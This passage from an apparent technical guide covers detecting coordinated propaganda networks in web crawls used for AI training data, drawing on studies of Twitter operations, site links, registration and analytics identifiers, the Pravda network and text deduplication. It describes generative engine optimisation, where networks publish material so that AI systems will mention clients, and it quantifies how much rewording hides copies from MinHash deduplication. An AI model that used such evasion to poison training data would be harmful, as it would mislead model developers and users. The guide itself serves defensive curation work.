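Suppose the group coordinates in M layers, such as links, hashtags and reposts, with the same signal strength in each. Adding a pair's scores across the layers multiplies the group's average by M but the random variation by only √M, so each boundary falls to 1/√M of its single-layer value. Four layers would halve it, and a group too weak to detect in any one layer could become detectable in the total.

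The gain was smaller in the 26 labelled Twitter operations. The calculation assumes that every pair can be tested in every layer, but a pair that shared a hashtag often had no links or reposts in common. In the median operation, the average pair could be tested in only 1.34 of the seven layers. Members of an operation were also active in different ways, so adding the layers diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones.

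When the researchers merged each pair's p-values across all seven kinds of action, between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations fell in the easy regime, depending on the null model. But all of them were already easy in at least one single layer. Merging also made it harder to pick out an operation's members. In the median operation, at most 22% of the accounts that the spectral method returned were members, and under one null model only 4% were.

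### Results on the 26 operations

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä placed 199 layers in the three regimes, including the merged ones. They estimated μ from the accounts that Twitter had labelled. Then they had the spectral method choose the accounts most likely to form the group, and measured how well its choice matched the labels:

| Null model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No signal | Median F1 in easy layers |
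|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 168 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Uniform-account | 162 | 26 | 10 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Account-activity | 107 | 24 | 51 | 17 | 0.56 |
| Item-virality | 72 | 13 | 14 | 100 | 0.35 |

The share of easy layers ranges from 36% to 84% for the same accounts and posts, depending only on what the researchers count as chance.

The median F1 was never above 0.04 in the hard and impossible layers, so the regimes predict where the method fails. They are less informative for layers with no signal, where the labelled accounts scored no higher on average than independent ones. Under the item-virality model, the method still had a median F1 of 0.23 in those layers, evidently because some individual campaign accounts stood out.

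Dense groups appeared almost everywhere. To test whether they were more than chance, the researchers shuffled the scores among the pairs and checked whether the real table had a larger top eigenvalue than the shuffled ones. Under the account-activity model, the real table's was larger in 46 of the 51 impossible layers, although the accounts the method selected matched the campaign better than a random choice in only 18. The groups the method returned were usually denser than the campaign. The test showed only that some accounts were more synchronised than others, although permutation tests like this are commonly used to show that a cluster is significant.

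Some of those dense groups may have been coordinated for other reasons. Seckin and colleagues, who assembled the data, warn that the ordinary accounts could include spammers, such as accounts promoting a cryptocurrency under a popular hashtag. Detecting these spammers would count as a false alarm.

The spectral method did best on reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, where its median F1 was 0.62. The highest in the earlier comparison of 20 methods was 0.39. Both figures benefit from the labels. For the spectral method, this is because the researchers told it how many campaign accounts to look for. An investigator of an unknown campaign wouldn't know that number and couldn't calculate the campaign's μ. The regimes are more useful for deciding in advance whether a search could succeed than for judging a group it has found.

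### Why the crudest null models did best

The uniform models' success is surprising, because they ignore daily routines and breaking news and so should perform worst. It is probably due in large part to how Seckin and colleagues collected the data. Their dataset includes the full histories of campaign accounts, which can cover years. For each ordinary account, it has at most 100 posts from the dates when the account used one of the campaign's hashtags, so the record often covers only a short period.

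Suppose two accounts use the same hashtag an hour apart. If each account's record lasts one day, the chance that two random times fall that close together is about 8%. If each record lasts five years, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The same behaviour therefore looks far more suspicious in a campaign account with a long record than in an ordinary account with a short one. A curator could easily create this problem by comparing the complete archive of a known propaganda site with a few pages from each ordinary site.

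The uniform models also give ordinary accounts scores that are too high. These scores should average 0, but in the merged data, the uniform-modality model gave ordinary pairs an average of 0.215 in the median operation, compared with 0.012 for the account-activity model. Even 0.012 is a serious error when there are many pairs. Among 10,000 accounts, it would add about 600,000 to the sum of all scores, while chance moves that sum by only about 7,000, so the sum test would be positive whether or not a group existed.

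A stricter null model reduces this bias, but it can also make the campaign look like chance. Under the item-virality model, the p-values of campaign pairs were almost indistinguishable from those expected by chance. The researchers don't have a null model that avoids both problems, and they call for new datasets with more realistic ordinary accounts.

### From 10,000 sites to the whole web

The paper applies its boundaries only to Twitter accounts. The figures below are this reference's own calculation, using the same formulas with numbers of websites. They assume a network of 150 sites with one hidden owner. The two largest populations are the domains in Common Crawl's web graphs for late 2023 and summer 2026.

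| Sites in the population | Information-theoretic boundary | Practical boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 0.34 | 6.7 |
| 93.9 million | 0.42 | 65 |
| 119.7 million | 0.43 | 73 |

A coordinated group among 10,000 sites can be detectable even when the evidence for each pair is very weak. In the paper's model of coordinated pairs, a signal of 0.63 means that half of the group's pairs have a p-value below about 0.32, compared with 0.5 by chance. One such pair is too little evidence to act on, but a group of 150 sites provides 11,175 pairs whose evidence can be combined.

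At the scale of the whole web, the same tests would need an average score of 65 or more, over three times the paper's cap of 20, so the group would fall short even if every pair in it had the highest possible score. Removing the cap would not solve this, because a score of 65 corresponds to a p-value of about 2 in 10²⁹, far beyond what anyone has checked. The information-theoretic boundary hardly rises, so the evidence might still be there in principle, but the fast tests couldn't find it.

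Campaigns on Twitter give a rough idea of how many websites the spectral test could search. For shared links, the average signal was 2.17 under the uniform-account model and 0.85 under the account-activity model. If 150 websites had a signal of 2.17, the test could detect them among up to about 100,000 sites. At 0.85, the limit would be about 16,000. Under the item-virality model, the average signal was slightly below zero, so the test would fail at any population size. Websites may produce stronger or weaker signals than Twitter accounts.

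All these figures assume that every pair of websites is compared. In practice, most pairs have no unusual link or passage in common. These pairs get a score of 0 without being compared, so they add no random variation, and the practical boundary falls. If each site overlapped with 10,000 others on average, and the overlaps were spread evenly, the spectral boundary for the whole web would be roughly the same as for a complete comparison of 10,000 sites. That estimate is optimistic, because a few popular pages and large sites connect to almost everything, which makes real overlaps very uneven. Skipping pairs also helps only if the campaign's own sites overlap often, since any of their pairs that are skipped count as 0 and lower the group's average.

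A curator should therefore narrow the search before testing, by language, by topic or by requiring sites to share rare items. Narrowing can make a campaign harder to detect if it splits the campaign's sites, because both fast tests lose sensitivity faster as the group shrinks than they gain it as the population shrinks. As a rule of thumb, cutting the population to a hundredth helps only if more than a tenth of the group remains. If a campaign's 150 sites were spread evenly over ten languages, dividing a population of 10,000 by language would leave 15 of them among each 1,000 sites, and the practical boundary would rise from 0.63 to about 2.3. For a multilingual network like Pravda, it would be better to narrow the search by shared topic or source than by language.

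A curator also has to test sites on different evidence from that used to select them. If the sites were picked because they published the same stories on the same days, their matching dates are no longer surprising. Selecting sites that share rare items and then testing their timing avoids this problem, because all four null models already take the shared items as given. But selecting sites this way would invalidate a test like Silva and colleagues', which measures whether the sharing itself is unusual.

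## Applying the method to websites

A co-action network can have websites as its nodes instead of accounts. Two domains then count as connected if they link to the same obscure page, use the same advertising account or publish the same story on the same day. The weighting and pruning work as they do for accounts, but a crawl supplies different evidence from a platform. These are the nearest equivalents:

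| Platform signal | Nearest equivalent in a crawl | Where a curator finds it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts share the same links | Two domains link to the same outside pages | Crawl record | Web designers and advertisers put the same links on unrelated sites |
| Posting time | Publication date | Crawl record, if the page gives a date; otherwise sitemaps and earlier crawls | Often gives only the day, and the site's owner can print any date |
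| Shared phone or login address | Shared server address | Crawl record | One server can host thousands of unrelated sites |
| Shared posting software | Shared template, or shared analytics or advertising identifier | Crawl record, in the page's source code | Agencies put one identifier on many clients' sites |
| Account creation date | Domain registration date or first security certificate | Elsewhere, in registration databases and certificate logs | An operator can buy an old domain |
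| Follower ties | Links from one domain to another | Crawl record and web graph | Honest newspaper chains link their sites, and a careful operator doesn't |

Shared links are the signal that applies most directly to websites. Under the weighting formula that Silva and colleagues use for accounts, a page that five out of a million sites link to has a weight of 12.2, while a page that 200,000 link to has a weight of 1.8. A curator should count each link once per site, because a link in a page template appears on every page. But the published accuracy figures for websites mostly concern direct links from one site to another, rather than shared links.

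### Links between sites

*Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues, 2021) compared 874 domains from public lists of misinformation sites with 888 popular sites. On the misinformation sites' home pages, 17.9% of links went to other sites on the misinformation list, compared with 0.62% on the popular sites. The gap narrowed when the researchers also collected links from the pages that the home pages linked to, with the shares at 9.27% and 1.03%.

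The resulting graph contained a cluster of eight domains ending in ".news", nearly all of which linked to one another. A registration lookup showed that one Arizona company, Webseed, owned all eight. Links from their inner pages led to a network of 102 ".news" domains with the same owner. The researchers also found three political sites that all linked to one another. Each was registered to a different company, but the researchers traced all three to one person.

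Sites that link heavily to each other may share an outlook rather than an owner. A community detection algorithm found another group of eight sites with about 45% of all possible links between them. Sehgal and colleagues cite reports that Russian intelligence appeared to control three of these, but they give no evidence that all eight had a common owner. Links can therefore help identify sites to investigate, but establishing common control requires other records.

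Waissbluth and Farid (2022), in *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation*, turned linking patterns into a classifier. They described each domain with three numbers:

- the share of sites linking to it that were on a disinformation list
- the share of sites it linked to that were on the list
- the ratio of incoming to outgoing links

The classifier was trained on 90% of 7,831 domains and correctly classified 95.1% of the rest, with a precision of 97.4% and a recall of 86.6%. A version that also used the sites' text and descriptive tags reached an F1 of 0.94.

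Their graph contained many small clusters in which every site linked to every other. One consisted of seven sites with names suggesting local newspapers in Connecticut, another of seven in Oklahoma, and another of eight in Alabama. These sites had similar layouts, advertisements and stories. According to NewsGuard, a company called Metric Media controlled them all.

Metric Media's sites made up 36.1% of the disinformation list, so the researchers repeated the test with only one site from each known network. The combined classifier's F1 fell to 0.81, and its recall fell from 93.7% to 74.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to a smaller and more varied dataset. Another likely reason is that most Metric Media sites in the original test had sister sites in the training data, which made them easy to recognise. The lower figures better indicate how the classifier would perform on an unfamiliar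 network.

The comparison group was also easy to distinguish because it came from the 10,000 most popular sites on the web. A curator would need to know how often the classifier flags honest chains of local newspapers, whose sites may link to each other just as densely.

Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, added information about the sites themselves. They bought data on 3,211 news domains with reliability ratings from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. The data included 24 attributes of each site, such as how many university sites linked to it, and the ten domains with the most links to and from it. A graph neural network, which classifies each site using its own attributes and those of its neighbours, identified unreliable sites with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best model using the attributes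 alone. On an older benchmark of 137 domains, attributes alone gave 0.96, so a high score there is little evidence of the value of links.

A site's outgoing links were generally more informative than its incoming links, perhaps because the owner chooses only the outgoing ones. This matters for a curator because anyone can link to an innocent site.

Carragher and colleagues also used links to discover new sites. They looked for link schemes, which are sites that publish huge numbers of links to raise other sites in search rankings. Starting from 1,179 unreliable domains, they found 270 suspected schemes, followed the schemes' other links to 11,600 candidates and narrowed these to about 2,000 with further classifiers. In a sample of 200 that they checked by hand, 47% often published misinformation, but 42% weren't news sites.

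*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), by the same researchers, tested an intervention against link schemes on a Common Crawl graph with 93.9 million domains and 1.6 billion edges. The researchers started with domains that linked to at least 200 known unreliable news sites. They then used an algorithm called Anti-TrustRank, which follows links backwards, to find other domains that linked heavily to these. Finally, they deleted all outgoing links from the suspected schemes and recalculated every domain's PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from other high-scoring sites.

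Unreliable news sites lost about 10% of their PageRank on average, and reliable ones about 2%. These figures measure the effect on search rankings, not how accurately the method finds link schemes. A stricter version looked for sites that linked heavily to both unreliable news and scam casinos. Of its 70 highest-scoring sites, 65 were link schemes, which is the study's closest equivalent to an accuracy figure. Of those 65, 25 belonged to one network that sold links through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace.

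The broader version also affected many innocent sites. About 7,000 fairly prominent domains lost at least half of their PageRank. Of the 3,200 whose category was known, 172 were law or government sites and 89 were universities. Carragher and colleagues suspect that link schemes include respectable sites as camouflage.

Common Crawl's graph shows whether one domain links to another but not how many times, so the researchers couldn't use a test for repetitive linking that had worked on the Ahrefs data. A curator could recover the counts from the crawl's metadata files, which list the links on each page. The graph also has no outgoing links for 47.7 million domains, about half of the total, so it provides no evidence of which sites their owners chose to link to.

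All of these studies looked for unreliable or manipulative sites. Their accuracy figures don't measure how well links identify sites that secretly work together.

### Registration, certificates and hosting

Setting up a website leaves records before the first article appears. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, tested whether these records could reveal a disinformation site early. They collected about 550 sites in each of three classes: disinformation, authentic news and everything else. They described each site with 33 features, of which 18 concerned the domain name and its registration, nine the security certificate that proves the site's identity to browsers, and six the hosting.

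Disinformation sites more often had cheap registrars, recent registrations and domain endings such as ".news". Authentic news sites tended to have old registrations with distant expiry dates. The classifier separated disinformation from the other two classes with an AUC of 0.95, mostly because of the domain features.

The researchers then ran the classifier on live data for five days, classifying 1.3 million sites. To check the results, they took 100 sites from each predicted class, using only sites that had also appeared on Twitter. Only five of the 100 sites classified as disinformation actually were.

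Hounsel and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop. Disinformation sites are rare among all new sites, and the training data was ageing. Only about a third of the disinformation sites in it were still online, while all of the news sites were, so the classifier may have learned to recognise dead sites. They still considered a precision of 0.05 usable, because a person could quickly reject the mistakes, and the pilot did find two disinformation sites that nobody had reported. But a curator who removed every flagged site automatically would delete 19 other sites for each disinformation site.

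About a dozen of the 33 features could come from a crawl, including the wording of the domain name, the server's location and the site's WordPress theme. The rest require outside databases, with historical records for older crawls. Hounsel and colleagues tried to reconstruct such records for 575 inactive disinformation sites and succeeded for 368.

Their classifier describes each site on its own, whereas a search for coordination would compare sites in pairs. For example, a certificate that covers two domains might be evidence that they are related. News companies often use one certificate for all their papers, but some cheap hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same certificate.

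An advertising or analytics identifier can be stronger evidence, because it shows which account receives the money or visitor statistics. Sites that show Google AdSense advertisements contain a publisher identifier that belongs to a single account holder. Google Analytics, which measures traffic, and Google Tag Manager, which manages other companies' code, use similar identifiers. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier investigation that used shared Analytics identifiers to expose a group of pro-Kremlin sites.

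The researchers visited 962,000 popular sites and found at least one such identifier on 525,493. They connected sites that shared identifiers, kept the strongest 5% of connections and used community detection to divide the remaining sites into groups. This gave 2,369 groups with about 11,000 sites in total, and 61% of the groups were pairs. They compared 40 groups by hand with the results of an older method. The new method's groups were better in 42.5% of cases, the same in 37.5% and worse in 20%. The researchers had no complete list of site owners to test against, so the method's precision and recall are unknown.

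Some groups initially contained thousands of sites because the sites were clients of intermediaries, companies that sell advertising space for many publishers and put their own identifier on each site. Papadogiannakis and colleagues left the intermediaries out. A curator could instead give an identifier less weight the more sites it appears on, as the social media methods do with popular links.

Of the sites that had publisher identifiers, 99.4% had them in the HTML, which is promising for a crawl. But the researchers used a browser that ran each page's scripts. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it would contain fewer identifiers. Only about a tenth of the sites had a publisher identifier. An operator with state funding may not need advertising income and can leave the identifier out.

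Hounsel and colleagues found that a feature based on Analytics identifiers did not make their classifier more accurate. This is consistent with the other results, since a shared identifier may show that two sites have the same owner without showing what kind of sites they are.

### How VIGINUM connected 193 sites

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) shows how investigators combine this evidence. VIGINUM is the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Portal Kombat is its name for the Pravda network. The investigation started from one site, pravda-fr.com, and expanded to related sites.

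Four other sites, aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking world, used the same server in Russia as the French one. All five had the same HTML structure, design and outgoing links. Four of the domains dated from June 24, 2023.

The Pravda sites looked similar to some sites VIGINUM already knew, which targeted Russian speakers in Ukraine. A search for sites with the word "ZOV" in one part of their source code found 41 of these sites. They used the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) as the Pravda sites, and their server addresses were in the same narrow range. VIGINUM concluded with high confidence that both groups belonged to the same infrastructure.

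The server addresses led to another 147 sites, some of them ten years old. Their shared design, sections and types of outgoing links suggested that they had a single administrator. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network* reports that VIGINUM concluded that TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, played a central role in creating and running the network.

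Most articles on the older sites covered topics such as local sport, festivals and institutions. A propaganda filter would pass many of them, but the sites' infrastructure links them to the network.

Some of the clues are weak. The shared address range, for example, belongs to a commercial provider, Reg.ru, which presumably has many other customers. VIGINUM doesn't report how many unrelated sites shared each feature, so nobody can calculate how likely the matches were by chance. But independent sites seem very unlikely to share all of a server, a template, an icon, a naming pattern and a registration date.

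A curator could find much of this in a crawl by searching the HTML before text extraction, since it contains the "ZOV" marker, the page structure and the outgoing links. The French site also listed its sources under each article, and one was a Telegram channel with only 474 subscribers. If several sites cited such an obscure channel, that would be strong evidence of coordination under any method that gives rare links more weight.

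Registration dates have to come from outside the crawl, and the icon's image file usually would too. The server address in a crawl record can also be misleading. VIGINUM had to try 255 possible addresses to find the Pravda sites' real one, checking which responded for pravda-fr.com. A curator can't run this test on an archive, and the original server may be gone by the time they examine an old crawl.

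### Dating a page

The fetch time in a crawl record can't replace the posting time. If forty sites publish an article in the same minute, the crawler may collect the copies days apart, and it may fetch two unrelated pages at almost the same time. A program that compared fetch times would mostly detect the crawler's schedule.

Applying the method to websites loses the detailed timing that VIGINUM used as evidence of automation. The network's French Telegram channel posted during every hour of the day and never more than nine times in an hour, which suggests a program with a fixed limit. This pattern is visible because Telegram records when each message appears. VIGINUM gives only daily totals for the websites.

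A sitemap may give a date for each page on a site, including pages the crawler never fetched. Comparing these dates across sites can show that several of them added hundreds of articles on the same days. But the dates are optional, and the site's owner writes them and could falsify them. They also usually refer to the last change, so a new page design can make an old article look recent. A sitemap downloaded today describes the site as it is now, and a site that has closed no longer offers one. Sitemaps are therefore most useful for monitoring suspected sites from now on.

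A page's first appearance in the archive is harder to fake, but it shows only that the page existed by then, which can be long after it was published. Common Crawl had archived hardly any of the Pravda network's English articles by November 2024, although the network had been publishing in English since the summer of 2023. Nearly all of the network's archived English articles would seem to date from 2025 if they were dated by first appearance.

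A domain's registration date is the earliest its owner could have started publishing there, but publication may begin months later. The German Pravda domain was registered on February 22, 2023, and its first article appeared four months later.

The last substitute is the date on the page, which may be in the visible text, in code meant for search engines or in the web address. It is the most precise substitute and the easiest to falsify. Comparing it with the other dates can expose some errors. A date later than the crawl must be wrong, and an article dated before its domain existed must have come from another site or have a false date.

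Even correct dates provide little evidence of coordination if they give only the day, because any two busy news sites will publish on the same days. The five Pravda sites, for example, published 152,464 articles between June 23 and September 19, 2023, or about 340 per site per day. The date becomes useful when combined with something rarer, such as several sites covering the same obscure story or linking to the same little-known channel on the same day.

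Registration times are sometimes much more precise. In VIGINUM's list, two domains for the Ukrainian city of Dnipro were created eight seconds apart on April 1, 2013. Two for Zaporizhzhia were created less than two minutes later, three seconds apart. Methods that look for accounts acting within seconds of each other could be applied to such records. They would also flag companies that buy domains in bulk to resell them, so a match in registration times would need supporting evidence from the sites' content.

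### From coordinated accounts to a list of domains

Social media can supply the timing data that web crawls lack. *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) collected 17.8 million posts on X about the American election, from May to July 2024. It compared the links that accounts had shared in May and kept the 34 accounts in the top 1% for eigenvector centrality.

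The accounts' profiles and links gave further evidence of coordination. Fifteen accounts had the same sentence in their profiles, with "click" misspelled as "clik". The group promoted six mock news outlets, and four of them (patriotvoice.site, conservativeon.site, americanvoice.site and digmedia.life) had identical content. These four sites also displayed the logo of a YouTube channel that some of the accounts promoted. The method used no information about the sites' politics or reliability.

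A curator could start with these six domains and search a crawl archive for other sites with the same articles, template or links to the YouTube channel. The archive might be the only place to find the original six, because all of them had gone offline by the time the study appeared. It will contain them only if the crawler visited during the short time they were online.

Iannucci and colleagues found that shared links were the weakest signal in Twitter's archives of influence operations. Links worked better here, probably because the accounts existed to send readers to particular sites. The same approach would miss a network that does little on social media. VIGINUM found that the Pravda sites' accounts on Telegram and the Russian network VK attracted very little attention.

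Domains that coordinated accounts share may also have no connection to the accounts' operators. Cinus and colleagues listed the domains that coordinated accounts shared most on Telegram and X, and many were established partisan outlets. Operators may promote a newspaper simply because they like its coverage. A domain found through social media should therefore be listed only as a suspect until the site's own links, code or registration connect it to the campaign.

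Classifiers based on sharing patterns can also miss connected sites. Sehgal and colleagues trained a second classifier on which Twitter users had shared each domain. It identified misinformation sites with an F1 of 0.75, but it failed to flag cancer.news and medicine.news, two of the eight Webseed sites they had identified using their link graph.

### Old domains and large platforms

An operator can keep a website from looking new by buying an established domain, which comes with an old registration date and years of links from other sites. Hounsel and colleagues count the added expense of evasion as an advantage of their method, but the price may not deter a well-funded campaign.

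Domains also change hands or purpose after a campaign. YourNewsWire, a site that fact-checkers had often criticised, moved to a new address and became NewsPunch. Carragher and colleagues found that more than half of the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. In their sample of 200 newly discovered sites, 8% were dead, 4% redirected to newer domains and 2% had stopped being news sites.

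A training corpus may combine crawls from many years, so the same domain can supply a local club's pages from 2015 and propaganda from 2024. A list of domains should therefore include the dates when the campaign controlled each one. Old links may help reveal a change of ownership, because they often outlast the content they pointed to. If hundreds of gardening sites link to a domain that now publishes war news, the domain has probably changed owners.

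Large legitimate platforms cause a different problem, because thousands of unrelated authors publish on the same domain. In the study of Common Crawl's graph, six of the ten domains with the highest Anti-TrustRank scores belonged to one link-selling network, but the ten also included Blogspot, WordPress and Wikipedia. Deleting these three would remove an enormous amount of ordinary text. On a blogging platform, a curator can often treat each blog's address as a separate site, but this doesn't work where all authors publish under one address, or for comments on other people's pages.

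*GEOHunter* (2026) mapped a network of this kind on Chinese platforms, including the video site Bilibili and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao. The network's accounts practised generative engine optimisation, publishing material so that AI systems will mention a client. The researchers had no list of the accounts, but every promotional article had to name its client, so they searched for known client names, collected new ones from the accounts that came up and searched again. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients or sharing copied titles with another account.

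The researchers stopped searching a platform when new members of the network made up, on average, less than 15% of the accounts returned over five searches. They found 2,397 accounts on one platform, 1,067 on another and 291 on a third. The true numbers are higher, because the search could find only accounts with a known client's name in their titles. Registration records, certificates and server addresses are the same for every author on a platform, so the researchers had to rely on names and copied wording.

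## Comparing text and writing style

A campaign that conceals its advertising accounts, hosting and registration records still has to publish text. A curator can compare that text in three ways. Near-duplicate matching finds documents with mostly the same wording, semantic similarity finds documents with the same meaning in different words, and stylometry looks for one writer's habits in documents on any subject. Methods that tolerate more rewording also match more documents that aren't coordinated, and stylometry needs far more text than most web pages contain.

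### How near-duplicate matching works

Developers already look for copied text so they can delete it. The usual method breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a few words. With three-word shingles, "The council approved a new bridge on Monday" has six, from "the council approved" to "bridge on Monday". A copy with "mayor" instead of "council" also has six, and four are the same. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Here it is 4/8, or 0.5.

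Comparing every pair of documents like this would take far too long for a web crawl, so a method called MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each document. The two sentences in the example contain eight different shingles between them, and any of the eight could have the lowest number. Both sentences have the same lowest number only if it belongs to one of the four shingles they share, which has a probability of 4/8, the same as their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the fraction of lowest numbers that match estimates how similar two documents are.

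Locality-sensitive hashing then makes it unnecessary to compare every list with every other. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the multilingual dataset in which Li and colleagues counted state media pages, gives typical settings. Its developers use five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. For documents with a Jaccard similarity of s, the probability of a match is

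1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Changing one word in the middle of a text alters five shingles, so small edits add up quickly. For a 600-word article in which the changed words are at least five words apart, the formula gives:

| Words changed | Jaccard similarity | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 62% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Replacing one word in fifteen is therefore enough to hide most pairs of copies. A large network is harder to hide than a single pair, because the program joins matching pairs into clusters. If each of 40 sites changed 20 words of its own choosing, any two copies would differ in about 40 places. Each copy would still match about two of the other 39 on average, and chains of these matches could join most of the network into one cluster.

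The same settings are poor at finding borrowed passages. Waight and colleagues counted two Chinese documents as a match if they shared about a fifth of their five-word sequences. Two such documents of equal length have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, and the FineWeb2 settings would match them with a probability of about three in ten million. Dividing the 112 numbers into 56 buckets of two would raise the probability to about one in two. But it would also match more than one in 200 pairs with a similarity of only 0.01, which is far too many among billions of documents. A curator could use these looser settings only on a small set of suspect documents.

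### What to save before removing copies

The near-duplicate step in the *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps no count of the copies it removes, and it also leaves some copies in place. The developers divided the pool into 32 shards and looked for near-duplicates only within each one. If they filled the shards at random, forty slightly edited copies of an article would land in about 23 shards, and one copy would survive in each. Only exact copies would reliably be reduced to one, because an earlier step removes them across the whole pool. The later step that cuts long repeated passages also works on separate shards.

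Before removing anything, a curator should save five things about each cluster:

- an identifier
- the number of copies
- the address of each copy
- the domain of each copy
- the date when each copy first appeared in the archive

The number of copies means little without knowing which domains they appeared on, because the largest clusters are mostly junk. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists the eight largest clusters in another web corpus, each with hundreds of thousands of documents. One came from a standard notice that a WordPress sitemap plugin produces, and another from a shop's explanation of why it couldn't describe a million items individually. Many smaller matches were the same page under slightly different addresses. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports a cluster of nearly a million low-quality documents, apparently advertisements, that remained in the DCLM dataset after filtering.

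Forty copies on forty domains deserve more scrutiny than a thousand copies on one domain, which are probably a single page with a thousand addresses. A curator could also build a co-action network from the clusters, treating each cluster like a link that several accounts have shared. If common items are given less weight, as is usual, sites that repeatedly appear together in small clusters would stand out, and newspapers that print the same Reuters stories would hardly stand out. The Twitter results suggest that this could work better than looking for shared links, but it is untested.

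### Extra weight for copied text

Some open pipelines keep the number of copies and use it to decide how often a document should appear in training. *FineWeb2* describes a 2024 scheme by Tang and colleagues that repeats a document three times if it has 2 to 5 duplicates, five times for up to 100, eight times for up to 1,000 and ten times above that. The reasoning is that people tend to copy text they find useful. Under this scheme, an article that a campaign publishes on forty sites appears five times in the training data, compared with once if it were published on a single site, which restores part of the volume that duplicate removal took away.

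*FineWeb2* criticises those weights because heavily copied documents are generally of lower quality. Its developers instead measured the share of documents that their quality filters removed at each cluster size. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, sizes with a rate above the overall average get a weight of 1, and the rest get weights in between. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both unique documents and the most heavily copied ones, so moderately copied documents get the highest weights. Most other languages they checked showed a similar pattern, although the best cluster size varied with the size of the corpus.

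Repeating documents in this way generally improved the models, so developers have a good reason to do it. But it could favour propaganda networks over spammers, because spam that appears a million times gets a low weight, while a decently written article on a few dozen sites may get a high one. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, also gives documents from larger clusters a higher weight and caps the weight for very large ones, but a cap that targets spam would probably not affect a network of forty sites.

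Neither pipeline's weights depend on how many owners the copies have. A curator could count owners instead of pages, so that forty sites with one owner would count once, but they would need to know where each copy appeared. The Portuguese pipeline makes this possible with an option to keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's identifier and size.

### Matching by meaning

Articles that a network has paraphrased thoroughly share few shingles, but an embedding model can still connect them. The model turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares the lists by cosine similarity.

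*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) used this method to follow stories across 4,076 news sites. The rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had classed 2,061 of these as reliable, 1,012 as mixed, and most of the other 1,003 as unreliable. The researchers visited every site daily from January 2022 to July 2023 and collected 29 million articles. Because one article often covers several subjects, they divided the articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words.

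The researchers chose a similarity threshold by testing the model on pairs of news articles that people had graded for whether they covered the same story. The best F1 was 0.793, at a threshold of about 0.50. They then grouped the passages with a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of stories to be set in advance. They dropped any cluster in which at least half of the passages came from one site, since these were mostly page headers and author biographies. This left 146,212 stories. When they checked 30 of the clusters by hand, 99.3% of the passages were in the right cluster.

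The threshold of 0.50 applies only to this model and task. *CuraWeb* (2026), which uses embeddings to remove redundant training text, considers only pairs with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Even at that level, technical documents can look redundant because they use the same specialist terms, so the pipeline requires evidence from several similar documents before it discards one. Some of its matches are the same page at different times, changed just enough for MinHash to miss the match.

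News sites normally cover the same events, which is a bigger problem for detecting coordination. Of the stories Hanley and colleagues found, 62.5% appeared on both reliable and unreliable sites. Some clusters weren't about events at all. The largest story in which unreliable sites published more articles than either other group was a general complaint about government censorship and propaganda, with 9,094 articles. Sites may appear together in such a cluster only because they share an opinion. An embedding can also place articles for and against the same policy close together, so the researchers used a second model to classify each passage's attitude to the people and things it mentioned.

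To find which sites copied from which, they used an algorithm called NetInf. It looks for the network of copying that best explains the stories' publication dates, assuming that every site got each story from exactly one other site. This uncovered a group of supposed local newspapers owned by Metric Media, the company whose sites Waissbluth and Farid had found through links. The result is encouraging because the method used no links or ownership records. But assuming that every story has a single source on the list makes ordinary reporting look like copying too. The average delay between an article and its supposed copy was 38.4 days, much longer than a newsroom or a coordinated network would normally need.

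Networks such as Pravda publish in several languages, and an article shares almost no shingles with its translation. Multilingual embedding models can match the two because they give a text and its translation similar lists of numbers. *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (2025) uses one to group news at several levels of detail. A similarity threshold that works for English may be wrong for pairs of other languages, so a curator would need graded examples in each language of interest.

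Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Specious Sites* (2023), an earlier paper by Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, explains that a popular clustering tool could not handle their 100,000 passages a day. The later system clustered all 428 million passages in the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100 processor. The finished Olmo 3 pool has about 23 times as many documents as that system had passages. If the time grew in proportion, clustering one passage from each document would take about nine months on one processor, or three days on a hundred. It would actually take longer, because a larger corpus contains more stories to compare each passage with, and computing the embeddings takes additional time. A curator could avoid much of this work by embedding only one document from each near-duplicate cluster, provided that the list of the cluster's domains still exists.

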